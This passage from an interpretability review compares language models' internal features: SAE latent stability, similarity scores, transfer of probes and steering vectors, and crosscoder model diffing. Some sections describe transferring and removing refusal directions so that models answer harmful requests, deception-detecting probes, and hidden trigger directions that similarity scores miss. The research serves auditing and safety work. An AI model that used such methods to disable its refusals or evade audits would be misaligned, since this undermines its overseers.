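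Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same part of activation space. For example, if activations point in every direction in a plane, one SAE might cover the plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each set can rebuild any vector in the plane, even though latent activations can't be negative. But no latent has a cosine above 0.5 with any latent in the other SAE, so the match rate is zero even though both SAEs describe the same plane.

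One test of this idea used artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds almost always recovered the other 80 features. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared across seeds only about 25% of the time.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of the unstable set in one SAE also described the unstable sets in other SAEs well. This agrees with the explanation, but the space is much larger than a plane, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of GPT-2's 768. Any fixed subspace of 460 dimensions contains, on average, 60% of the squared length of a random direction, so some overlap would occur by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results support one mechanism but don't prove that it causes every unstable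 latent.

The explanation also suggests why more data may not help. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that if every run approaches the same set of well-separated features, the encoder and decoder matchings will agree with probability approaching 1 as the data grow. The plane example has no such set, so this result does not apply to it.

Lim and colleagues found that latents close to their ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE reappeared more often than isolated ones, which fits the explanation less well. They had expected latents in crowded parts of the dictionary to be less stable, because an SAE has more freedom to arrange directions there.

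The matches in crowded regions are probably real, although crowding could make it easier for an unrelated latent to pass the 0.7 threshold. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing activations. Stable latents had a median correlation of 0.90 with their best matches and almost none with their second-best matches, and the agreement was strongest in the most crowded regions.

Lim and colleagues also found a low-compute way to flag latents that are unlikely to reappear. They trained a classifier on six statistics from a single SAE, including crowding and how often a latent fires. Given a random stable latent and a random unstable one, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time.

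Measuring stability can reveal failures that scores for automatic descriptions don't detect. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, but some still had descriptions that scored well.

### Do matched latents have the same effect?

Two latents can have the same decoder direction and still be active on different inputs. Comparing individual features should therefore include testing whether removing a latent has the same effect as removing its match. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) ran this test between two SAEs trained on the same vision encoder, for both DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li used the Hungarian algorithm to match the latents by decoder direction.

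For each pair, Li removed one latent's contribution from the activations and recorded the change in the model's output, δ. He then restored the original activations, removed the matching latent and recorded the change δ′. The error is

Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

summed over images, and a pair passes if this is at most 0.25. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random decoder directions.

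The same formula, applied to what the latents add at their own layer, shows why a cosine of 0.7 is not enough. Let c be the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ the cosine between the two latents' lists of activations, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. The error at that layer is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

which can't be lower than 1 − c²ρ². If c is 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even when the two latents are active on exactly the same inputs. To pass at this layer, a pair needs cρ to be at least 0.87. Li found that this check predicted the result at the model's output correctly for at least 98.7% of pairs on the first set of test images.

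Many of the latent pairs usually counted as shared are therefore not interchangeable. This doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is missing from one SAE, because a latent in one may correspond to a combination of several in the other.

### Comparing how two models arrange their latents

Decoder cosines have no meaning between two separately trained models, because their activation spaces have no common axes and may differ in width. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by comparing relations between latents instead of the latents themselves. They asked whether two latents that point in similar directions in one model have counterparts that point in similar directions in the other. The method has five steps:

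1. Run the same text through both models and record all latents. For each latent in one SAE, find the latent in the other with the highest activation correlation.
2. Discard a pair if either latent responds strongly to punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding. Keep only pairs that have at least one word in common among the five tokens that activate each latent most.
3. Discard pairs with very low correlations and cases where several latents have the same partner.
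4. Put the decoder directions of the remaining latents into two matrices, with matching latents in the same row, and calculate two similarity scores.
5. Shuffle the rows of one matrix many times and calculate the scores again, to show what random pairings of the same latents produce.

The first score is SVCCA, which averages linear correlations between the main directions of two matrices. Its rows normally stand for inputs, but here they stand for latents. The second is representational similarity analysis (RSA), the rank correlation between two lists of pairwise distances, which here are distances between latents. If w_i and w_j are the decoder directions of latents i and j in one model, and w′_i and w′_j are those of their partners, the two lists contain

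D_ij = ‖w_i − w_j‖ and D′_ij = ‖w′_i − w′_j‖.

Suppose the latents for "king" and "queen" are 0.5 apart in one model, while "carrot" is 1.3 from "king" and 1.4 from "queen". If the corresponding distances in the other model are 0.7, 1.2 and 1.3, the distances rank in the same order, so RSA is 1. Rotating either space doesn't change the score.

Lan and colleagues found the highest scores between middle layers. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. An RSA of 0.195 means that the ranking of distances between features in one model only weakly predicts the ranking in the other. One reason may be that most directions in a large dictionary are nearly perpendicular, so tiny differences determine how their distances rank.

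### Results for groups of concepts

Lan and colleagues also compared latents for particular subjects. They made a list of words for each subject and selected the latents that had one of these words among the five tokens that activated them most strongly. The table shows results for one middle layer of Pythia-70M and one of Pythia-160M. The last column gives √(2/(πn)), the average size of a single correlation between two unrelated lists of n numbers.

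| Group | Pairs (n) | RSA | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled | One chance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

All six groups scored significantly higher than shuffled pairs from the same group. Between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, five of the six did, with SVCCA scores from 0.30 to 0.66, but the countries group narrowly missed significance.

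The last two columns are almost identical, which suggests that these SVCCA scores compare only one main direction from each model. Averaging over two directions would give a chance score of about 0.23 for emotions and 0.08 for time. Keeping all the directions would give a perfect score for any pairing of 24 latents in 512 dimensions (see the section on SVCCA). If the scores for whole dictionaries use the same setting, the 0.70 for the two Gemma models also describes one direction out of more than 2,000. This could explain why SVCCA was so much higher than RSA, which uses all the directions.

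The groups are also less coherent than their names suggest. In the emotions group, the most common word in both models was "free", which usually has nothing to do with emotion.

### What the filter does to the conclusion

Filtering kept only 10% to 30% of the pairs in most comparisons, and 7% between Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, so the scores describe a selected minority of latents. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that similar subspaces exist, not that whole dictionaries are alike.

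The filter has a large effect on the score. When Lan and colleagues compared two SAEs with different seeds on a small model trained on children's stories, removing latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing latents for seven randomly chosen tokens didn't change the score. They suggest that latents for punctuation are hard to match because they may represent the preceding text. One latent might fire on the exclamation mark after a name and another on the exclamation mark after a verb about food. If so, the filter removes some of the latents that depend most on context.

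The filter also makes the comparison with random pairings too easy, because every real pair shares a strongly activating word and most shuffled pairs don't. Two models could pass the test just because they place latents for related words in similar arrangements, even if the two models' latents respond to those words in quite different contexts. A stricter test would shuffle partners only among latents that respond to the same word.

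A discarded pair doesn't show that the models differ, either, because the Gemma comparison used only 22,500 tokens, too few to match rare latents reliably.

Some pairs that pass the filter have similar activations but different arrangements in the two models. Lan and colleagues report that a set of pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 can have an SVCCA of 0.03. For one pair of Pythia layers, SVCCA was 0.03 when several latents could share a partner and 0.35 when they couldn't. Correlation shows that latents respond to the same tokens, which is evidence of shared features. SVCCA compares the arrangement of the directions in which the models write those features.

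As a control, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs for the trained Pythia-70M with SAEs for a copy whose weights were random except in the embedding layer. Both scores were very low, and only about 1% of the pairs survived the filter. This is good evidence that the method detects something that training produces. But the 1% isn't comparable to the usual 20%, because the researchers trained these SAEs themselves on only 100 million tokens. With such SAEs, only 2% to 4% of the pairs survived even between trained models.

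### Sparse features and raw activations

Despite these differences between dictionaries, SAE latents can make similarities between models easier to see. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* compares 30 representations of pictures and captions from vision models, language models and models trained on both. The researchers trained a TopK SAE on each representation, then measured how much each input's 10 nearest neighbours overlapped between models. The overlap was usually higher for the SAE latents than for the original activations, especially between vision and language models. Most exceptions were pairs of models that represented the same type of data.

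This is consistent with the poor match rates across seeds. Neighbour overlap measures whether inputs with similar latent activations in one SAE also have similar activations in the other, so it can be high even when individual latents have no counterparts. In the plane example, no latents match, but inputs that are close together in the plane still activate similar combinations of latents within each SAE.

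Some of the improvement may simply come from removing latents that were active on more than 10% of the inputs, since these might have made many unrelated inputs look alike. In a separate test, just subtracting the mean from the original activations and rescaling them increased the overlap for every pair of models.

They also matched the latents of different models one to one and compared the agreement with that on shuffled inputs. The agreement was thousands of standard deviations above chance, but this doesn't show how many latents match, because even slight agreement can be highly significant in a large dataset.

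### Differences between models or between SAEs

Lan and colleagues' results show how easily one can mistake a difference between SAEs for a difference between models. When they trained two SAEs with different seeds on Pythia-70M, the average SVCCA for the same layer was 0.376, lower than the 0.70 between two different models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They also compared one of their SAEs with a public SAE trained on the same Pythia model but with different text, and found almost no similarity at two of the five layers.

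Differences between SAEs can also make closely related models appear more or less alike. About half of the pairs survived between Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version, with an SVCCA of 0.84. For the two Llama models, the figures were 7% and 0.3, but their SAEs differed in type and one had twice as many latents as the other, which may have lowered both figures. The similarity between Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version may instead be overstated. If their SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had the same shape, they started from identical weights, which could have made them more alike than independent SAEs would be.

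A comparison between models needs a second SAE for at least one of them, trained in the same way from a different seed. If 30% of the latents match between two SAEs on the same model and 25% match between SAEs on two different models, most of the mismatch between the models can come from the SAEs alone. The comparison of Pythia with Mamba included such an extra SAE.

To show that one model lacks a feature that another has, a researcher needs to train several SAEs on each model. Suppose a latent reappears in half of the SAEs trained on model A, and none of five SAEs trained on model B contains a counterpart. If B had the feature and it appeared in B's SAEs equally often, the probability that it would be absent from all five would be 1 in 32, compared with 1 in 2 for a single SAE.

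It also helps to compare the models without SAEs. If a linear stitch fitted directly to the activations can reproduce each model's activations from the other's on new text, but few latents match, the SAEs are the more likely cause of the mismatch. A probe for a specific feature can show whether the stitch missed it.

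## Transferring probes and steering vectors between models

Researchers can also compare two models one direction at a time, without training sparse autoencoders. They find a direction for a concept in model A, convert it with a map fitted on unrelated text, and test whether it works in model B. A probe transfers if it still detects the concept in B's activations. A steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, transfers if it changes B's behaviour in the same way. Probe transfer is evidence that the models share information about the concept, while steering transfer comes closer to testing whether they also use that information in the same way.

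### Two rules for carrying a direction

Let h_A and h_B be the two models' activation vectors for the same text, each at one chosen layer. An affine map predicts B's activations from A's:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b,

where M is a matrix and b a constant vector. This is the same kind of map as a directly matched linear stitch. Researchers usually fit it by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large entries in M. They fit a second map in the other direction, h_A ≈ M′h_B + b′. M′ is not simply the inverse of M, which doesn't exist when the models have different widths.

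Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, derive a different transfer rule for each kind of direction. A steering vector δ is a change in activations. If A's activations change from h_A to h_A + δ, the predicted activations of B change by

M(h_A + δ) + b − (M h_A + b) = Mδ,

so a steering vector travels by the forward map.

A probe is a list of weights w that turns activations into a score, wᵀh_A. To get the same score from B, one first estimates A's activations from B's and then applies the probe:

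wᵀ(M′h_B + b′) = (M′ᵀw)ᵀh_B + wᵀb′.

The weights to use in B are therefore M′ᵀw, the original probe's weights multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map's matrix. The constant wᵀb′ shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change how texts rank, but it matters to an auditor who sets an alarm at a fixed score.

Suppose model A has two neurons with activations a and b, and model B has the same two neurons, but with activations 10a and b. A probe in A with weights (1, 1) reads a + b. To read the same quantity in B, the weights must be (0.1, 1), because 0.1 × 10a + b = a + b. A steering vector that raises both a and b by 1 is (1, 1) in A but (10, 1) in B. Using (10, 1) as a probe in B would give 100a + b, which hardly reflects b. Probes and steering vectors transform the same way when the map from A to B is a rotation, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose.

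### What to compare the result with

A probe or steering vector made directly in model B from labelled examples gives a natural upper bound on how well a transferred one can perform. Researchers usually report the transferred direction's performance as a fraction of that bound.

Steering experiments also need a comparison with random vectors of the same size, because adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes its behaviour. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, cite a study by Syed (2026) that transferred a misalignment direction across four model families. The direction changed the models' behaviour, but random vectors changed it about as much.

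To test whether the correspondence between the models matters, researchers fit a shuffled map, pairing A's activations for each text with B's activations for a different text. As another control, they put a random direction from A through the correct map to check whether the map would turn any direction into one that steers B.

Finally, a direction can appear to steer well only because it disrupts the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measure how much each intervention changes B's next-token predictions on neutral sentences, and compare all steering vectors at the same level of change.

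### Probes transferred better than steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, each at a layer just under halfway through the model. They mainly studied truthfulness, using true and false answers to questions, and sentiment, using positive and negative reviews. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia.

They first showed that the best probe for a concept is usually not the best steering vector, even within one model. A simple case explains why. Suppose one neuron carries the concept plus some noise, and a second neuron carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second neuron from the first, which cancels the noise. But the concept changes only the first neuron, so a push along the probe's direction is partly wasted on the second. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions of the form

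w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the mean activations for texts with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance within those two groups. A small λ corrects for noise, and a very large λ gives Δμ itself. Probing worked best at fairly small values of λ and steering at larger ones. For truthfulness, the direction near the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as Δμ did.

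They therefore transferred the best probe with the probe rule and Δμ with the steering rule, and also tried each with the wrong rule. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the range over six ordered pairs of models, with each result given as a share of the improvement from B's own direction, measured over chance for probes and over no steering for steering vectors.

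| Transferred direction | Truthfulness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, probe rule | 81% to 91% | 86% to 91% |
| Probe, steering rule | 10% to 87% | −10% to 86% |
| Steering vector, steering rule | 44% to 69% | 65% to 93% |
| Steering vector, probe rule | −13% to 61% | 5% to 85% |

With the correct rules, the probe kept a larger share than the steering vector in 11 of the 12 cases. For a third concept, questions the model can't answer, probes kept 89% to 96%. Steering vectors produced 30% to 79% of the target's own increase in "I don't know" answers to questions it had been answering wrongly and with low consistency.

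The gap between probes and steering vectors is less certain than these figures suggest. AUROC changes little near its maximum, so a transferred probe can lose a third of its separation between the two groups and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. The probes kept 65% to 79% of that separation, and by this measure they beat the steering vectors in 9 cases instead of 11. Under the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance, nine cases were inconclusive. The cases also overlap because they all involve the same three models.

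Two of the sentiment results show why testing behaviour can be more informative than comparing angles. The vectors transferred from Llama and Qwen to Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own Δμ, yet they steered Gemma about 70% as strongly as Δμ did. Most of Gemma's Δμ apparently lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment.

### Steering towards a language

Chen and colleagues transferred probes and steering vectors using the same maps they had used to stitch together smaller and larger models of the same family. They trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight classification tasks, mapped Pythia-160M's activations into the smaller model's space, and applied the probes to them. Average accuracy was similar to that of probes trained on Pythia-160M itself.

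Chen and colleagues built steering vectors that made Gemma 2 models answer in a particular language. Each vector was the difference between a model's mean activations on 100 passages in that language and on their English counterparts. They transferred the vectors between the 2B and 9B models and tested them on 163 prompts, none of which asked for a particular language. They scored each transferred vector by dividing the share of answers it produced in the right language by the share the model's own vector produced. For most languages this ratio was close to either 0 or 1, so the transferred vector worked either hardly at all or about as well as the model's own. The average over languages suggests moderate success, which most languages did not show.

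Transfer tended to work better for more common languages, possibly because the maps were trained on general internet text, which has fewer examples of rare languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than vectors for languages.

### Maps from output embeddings

A map between models can be fitted to their output embeddings instead of their activations. Each token has an output embedding, a vector that the model compares with its final activations to compute how likely that token is to come next. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) uses least squares to fit a map from one model's output embeddings to another's over 100,000 tokens.

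Lee and colleagues used these maps to transfer steering vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. In most cases, the transferred vectors changed the larger model's choice between two written answers much as its own vectors did. Vectors for reducing toxic language also transferred between most GPT-2 models.

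They explain this by noting that adding a token's output embedding to the final activations makes that token more likely. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a change made in an earlier layer can partly persist to the final layer. This explanation suits behaviours associated with particular words. For example, the words closest to a vector for short-sighted choices included "simpler" and "immediate".

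However, an output embedding is a list of weights that turns activations into a score, so it should follow the rule for probes. Using a map fitted to output embeddings on steering vectors is therefore justified only if the map is close to a rotation. This is plausible because Lee and colleagues found that the angles between token embeddings are similar across most models of the same family, though Gemma 2 was an exception.

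### How close the maps are to rotations

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested the rotation idea across model families. For a word with output embedding u, they calculated

v = Jᵀu,

where J is a matrix that describes how a small change at a given layer affects the last layer, averaged over many texts. The vector v is the direction at that layer that most increases the word's score. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between two models' vectors for 6,000 words, then used it to carry the vectors of 300 other words that shared no stem with the first set. They did this for 56 ordered pairs drawn from 17 language models.

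They judged the results by side effects. A push towards "dog", for instance, should also make "puppy" more likely. For each test word, they compared how the rotated vector and the receiving model's own vector changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words:

| Map between the models | Rank correlation, middle layer | Rank correlation, late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
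| Linear map from output embeddings alone | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Shuffled rotation | about 0 | about 0 |

Murphy and Brostow say the rotation recovers 92% of what the best linear map achieves. That figure is a ratio of correlations, so it describes the pattern of side effects, not the strength of steering. The output embeddings alone accounted for much of the agreement in these layers. Nearer the input, at 20% to 33% of the depth, the embeddings gave correlations of only 0.44 to 0.48, compared with about 0.85 for the method that uses J.

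The same method partly worked between language models and image classifiers trained without text. A rotated word vector raised the score of the matching image class in all 437 pairs of models, but on average only 23% as much as the classifier's own vector did. The scores of closely related classes also rose, by about two thirds as much as the matching class's score.

Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each block uses it, which is one reason to expect rotations. The next block can undo a rotation because rotations preserve length, but it can't undo most kinds of stretching. This gives the angles within one model a definite meaning, but it doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that both models learn the same relations among concepts from the world, and they leave testing this to future work.

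Sadeghi and Becker's results also suggest that rotations are a good approximation. A rotation fitted on their neutral texts transferred probes about as well as the more flexible affine map in 10 of 12 cases. The exceptions were the two sentiment probes transferred into Gemma, which kept 57% and 76% with the rotation, compared with 86% and 91% with the affine map.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the stronger claim that models differing only in their seed have the same activations up to a rotation. The evidence comes from nine Pythia-70M models and a much smaller transformer. An SAE from one Pythia seed reconstructed another seed's activations very badly, but after a rotation it explained 85% to 99% of their variance. This high explained variance is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in the small transformer an SAE also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise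 with the same mean and covariance as the activations. The latents also matched only partly, with average correlations of 0.25 to 0.44 between Pythia seeds after rotation.

McCann also added three steering vectors from one Pythia seed to the others without rotating them. The vectors changed the other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original seed's, which indicates disruption rather than successful steering. McCann predicts that rotating the vectors first would solve this, but did not test this.

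### When the map is at fault

Armstrong and colleagues showed how strongly transfer depends on the text used to fit the map. They used 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, in all 110 ordered pairs. One of their directions was the difference between a model's mean activations for harmful and harmless requests. Adding it makes a model refuse even harmless requests. Another direction helped models pick the correct answer in two multiple-choice tests, ARC and TruthfulQA. The table shows how much of the effect of the target's own direction the transferred one achieved:

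| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| Ordinary questions and unlabelled prompts from the task | 102% | 88% | 98% |

Random directions had at most 1% of the effect on refusal. When task prompts were used to fit the map between models, model size made little difference. A direction transferred from a 1B Llama model steered the 70B model as well as the 70B model's own direction did.

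The reason lies in ridge regression. Consider one principal component of A's activations on the map's training text, and let s be the sum of its squared values over that text. If the penalty has strength λ, the part of a direction that lies along this component keeps only a fraction

s / (s + λ)

of its length. If the component never varies in the training text, s is 0 and the map deletes that part of the direction. Armstrong and colleagues' coverage score is the length of what remains divided by the original length. For a direction made up equally of a component with s = 99λ and one with s = 0, the score is 0.99/√2, or 0.70. Calculating it takes no labels and no activations from B, and in more than 16,000 runs it tracked how well directions transferred.

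Coverage depends on the form of the text as well as its topic. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but the map was fitted only on questions, while the direction for correct answers applies to a question followed by a possible answer.

Poor coverage could also explain part of the gap between probes and steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker report that their maps predicted 48% to 70% of the variance on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

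Adding task prompts improves transfer but makes its success less informative about the models. If the map sends A's average activations for harmful and harmless requests to B's corresponding averages, it also sends A's refusal direction exactly onto B's, because the map is affine. This could happen with any two models that separate harmful from harmless requests, however differently they represent everything else. The 54% from ordinary questions is therefore better evidence of shared geometry, while the 102% is more relevant to someone who wants a working tool. The control suggested for stitches, which pairs each input with a different one from the same category, would show whether the map conveys more than the two categories.

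The choice of layers can matter as much as the choice of text. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) tested vectors that suppress refusal and measured the share of harmful requests that succeeded. For transfer from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 2.4% when the researchers matched layers by relative depth and 84.0% when they learned which layers correspond. For transfer from the same source to Qwen2.5-1.5B, matching by relative depth did better, with 51.8% against 20.4%. A single failed transfer is therefore weak evidence about whether two models are compatible. It is stronger evidence if the direction has high coverage, the same map transfers other directions well, and B's own direction works at the chosen layer.

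### Deception probes across model families

One of the most valuable transfers for safety would be a probe that is trained on models known to be lying and also detects lies in a new model. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports such a transfer between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and SmolLM2-1.7B.

Nyoma's method replaces each activation vector with a list of its cosine similarities to the model's activations for 48 neutral anchor texts. The anchor texts are the same for every model, so a probe trained on one model's lists can be applied directly to another's, without fitting a map between the models. The method assumes that the models' activations differ mainly by a rotation, because stretching the space unevenly changes the cosines.

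The models answered questions about 24 facts, once normally and once when told to play a role in which a false answer was true. Probes transferred between model families with an average AUROC of 0.933 (range 0.87 to 0.98). When Nyoma also changed the kind of lie, from role-play to a bluffing game or the reverse, the average was 0.821.

The instructions to lie were longer than the plain questions, so a probe could partly be detecting length or format. After Nyoma padded the plain questions with filler to equalise the lengths, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still scored 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Since chance is about 0.5, a score near 0 means the probe rated almost every padded honest answer as more deceptive than the lies, so it must respond to something other than deception. Nyoma leaves the Phi-3 result unresolved because that model reacts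 unusually strongly to the filler.

The evidence is also narrow. The models are small, the results depend on the chosen anchor texts, and the models lied because they were told to. A model that deceives without being told to may have different activations.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments within single models. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters and 70% to 80% for models above 7 billion. The tasks differ, but the contrast with Nyoma's results suggests that an instruction to role-play may be easier to detect than deception itself. Boxo and colleagues also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that encode deception, depending on the model, so transferring one direction does not show whether the others have counterparts in another model.

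It makes sense to check that a deception probe works on other kinds of lies in its own model before transferring it to another. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trains probes on role-play and tests them on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). If a probe fails such a test, its failure in another model can't be attributed to a difference between the models.

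### Detecting a concept and changing it

Even perfect transfer doesn't show that model B uses the direction the probe reads. Armstrong and colleagues cite Usama and Chang (2026), who found that several models shared information that had little causal influence on the models' predictions.

Nyoma found a similar gap within Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding the deception direction to honest runs produced no plausible false answers in eight cases, and subtracting it from deceptive runs did not restore the truth in any of eight. An earlier, looser criterion counted any answer without the correct word as a success and gave eight out of eight, but the outputs were incoherent because the intervention was too strong. The model might still use this information, since lying might depend on several directions at once or on a different layer.

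Removing a direction gives stronger evidence that a model uses it than adding it does, since adding it can trigger behaviour that the model normally produces in another way. When Armstrong and colleagues removed a transferred refusal direction from every layer, a safety classifier flagged 33% to 54% of the answers to harmful requests as unsafe, depending on the map. The classifier flagged 53% when they removed the target model's own direction, and 6% to 8% when they removed a random direction or none. The target models therefore relied on much the same direction to refuse, at least for the kinds of harmful request tested.

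## Auditing a new model with features named on other models

Researchers have described many features of a few open models, and an auditor would like to reuse that work on each new model. The three ways to do this each require a different kind of similarity between the new model and the known ones.

### Three audit plans

1. Reusing descriptions: the auditor finds latents in the new model that correspond to latents someone has already described, and takes over the descriptions. This requires shared features. A latent described as "requests for dangerous chemicals" has to respond to the same inputs in the new model, including the unusual ones that matter most in an audit.
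2. Running an existing detector: the auditor transfers a probe from a known model to the new one. This requires shared information about a single property, along with a map between the models that preserves it.
3. Finding what is new: the auditor looks for anything the new model represents that the known models don't. The new model need not resemble the others, but the auditor needs a nearly complete account of what the others represent. Otherwise, whatever that account leaves out will look new.

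A detector finds only what someone thought to look for, and reused descriptions cover only features that a known model has. Both could miss a hidden goal that only the new model has, or a trigger phrase that only it responds to. Finding these requires searching for what is new in the model, and measuring average similarity doesn't help with that.

### A hidden direction that similarity scores miss

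Suppose two models agree exactly on 100 independent directions, each with variance 1. The second model also has one extra direction, which holds 0.1% of its variance. The variance of the extra direction is v ≈ 0.1, and linear CKA between the models is

100 / √(100 × (100 + v²)) ≈ 0.99995.

Other similarity scores are no better at revealing the extra direction. The mean canonical correlation is 1, because every direction in the smaller model correlates perfectly with one in the larger model. SVCCA with a 99% cut-off discards the extra direction before the comparison. Normalised Bures similarity is 0.9995, even though it gives small directions more weight than CKA does.

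A direction with so little variance can still be very strong when it is active. If it is active on only one input in 10,000, a variance of 0.1 means that its activation on that input is about 32. It would dominate the layer on that input, because the other 100 directions together give a typical activation vector a length of only 10. A sample of 1,000 inputs would contain no such input about 90% of the time, and CKA would then be exactly 1.

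A stricter threshold for CKA wouldn't solve the problem, because harmless differences lower the score much more than the differences an auditor is looking for. In the BERT experiment described earlier, changing only the seed had a larger effect on CKA than deleting 90% of a layer's principal components. CKA averages over everything the models represent, so an auditor needs a list of the differences instead.

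### Crosscoders

Researchers call the search for such a list model diffing, after the software tools that show what changed between two versions of a program. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a tool for it, the crosscoder. This is a sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of two or more models with one set of latents. For models A and B, it computes

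f = ReLU(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + b),

where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations on the same text. Each latent has a single activation, computed from both models, but a separate decoder direction for each model. Training minimises

‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖d_A,i‖ + ‖d_B,i‖),

where ĥ_A and ĥ_B are the rebuilt activations and d_A,i and d_B,i are the decoder directions of latent i. The last term is an L1 penalty, which keeps most latents inactive.

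A crosscoder removes the need to match two separately trained SAEs, which often learn different features even on the same model. Researchers classify each latent by comparing the lengths of its two decoder directions, one for each model. A latent counts as shared if the lengths are about equal, and as specific to one model if its decoder direction for the other model has a length close to zero.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on a middle layer of both Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model Anthropic fine-tuned it from. The latents fell into three distinct groups. Most were shared, and each model had between four and five thousand of its own. Some of the model-specific latents had clear meanings, but most didn't.

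The two decoder directions of a shared latent nearly always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand shared latents they were unrelated or partly opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way. An auditor who looked only at model-specific latents would miss such changes.

### Shared features that look model-specific

Two flaws in the L1 penalty can make a shared feature seem specific to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls them complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

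Complete shrinkage affects features that are weaker in one model. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in a chat model and 0.1 in its base model, and λ is 0.2. For the base model, the crosscoder has to choose a strength B that minimises

(0.1 − B)² + 0.2B.

The best choice is B = 0, because any positive value increases the penalty by more than it reduces the error. For the chat model, the same calculation gives 0.9. The latent therefore looks specific to the chat model, although the base model has the feature too.

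Latent decoupling can occur even when a feature is equally strong in both models. A crosscoder can represent such a feature with one shared latent that has a decoder direction of length 1 in each model. It can also use two latents that fire on the same text, each with a decoder direction of length 1 in a different model. The reconstruction and the total penalty are the same, so training does not favour the shared latent. The two-latent solution adds a false difference to each model's list.

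To detect both flaws, Minder and colleagues took each latent that appeared specific to the chat model and measured how well it could explain the base model's activations. They found the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β f d_chat − h_base‖²

over many texts, then divided it by the corresponding multiplier for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. By applying the same calculation separately to what the crosscoder had rebuilt and to what it had missed, they could tell the two flaws apart.

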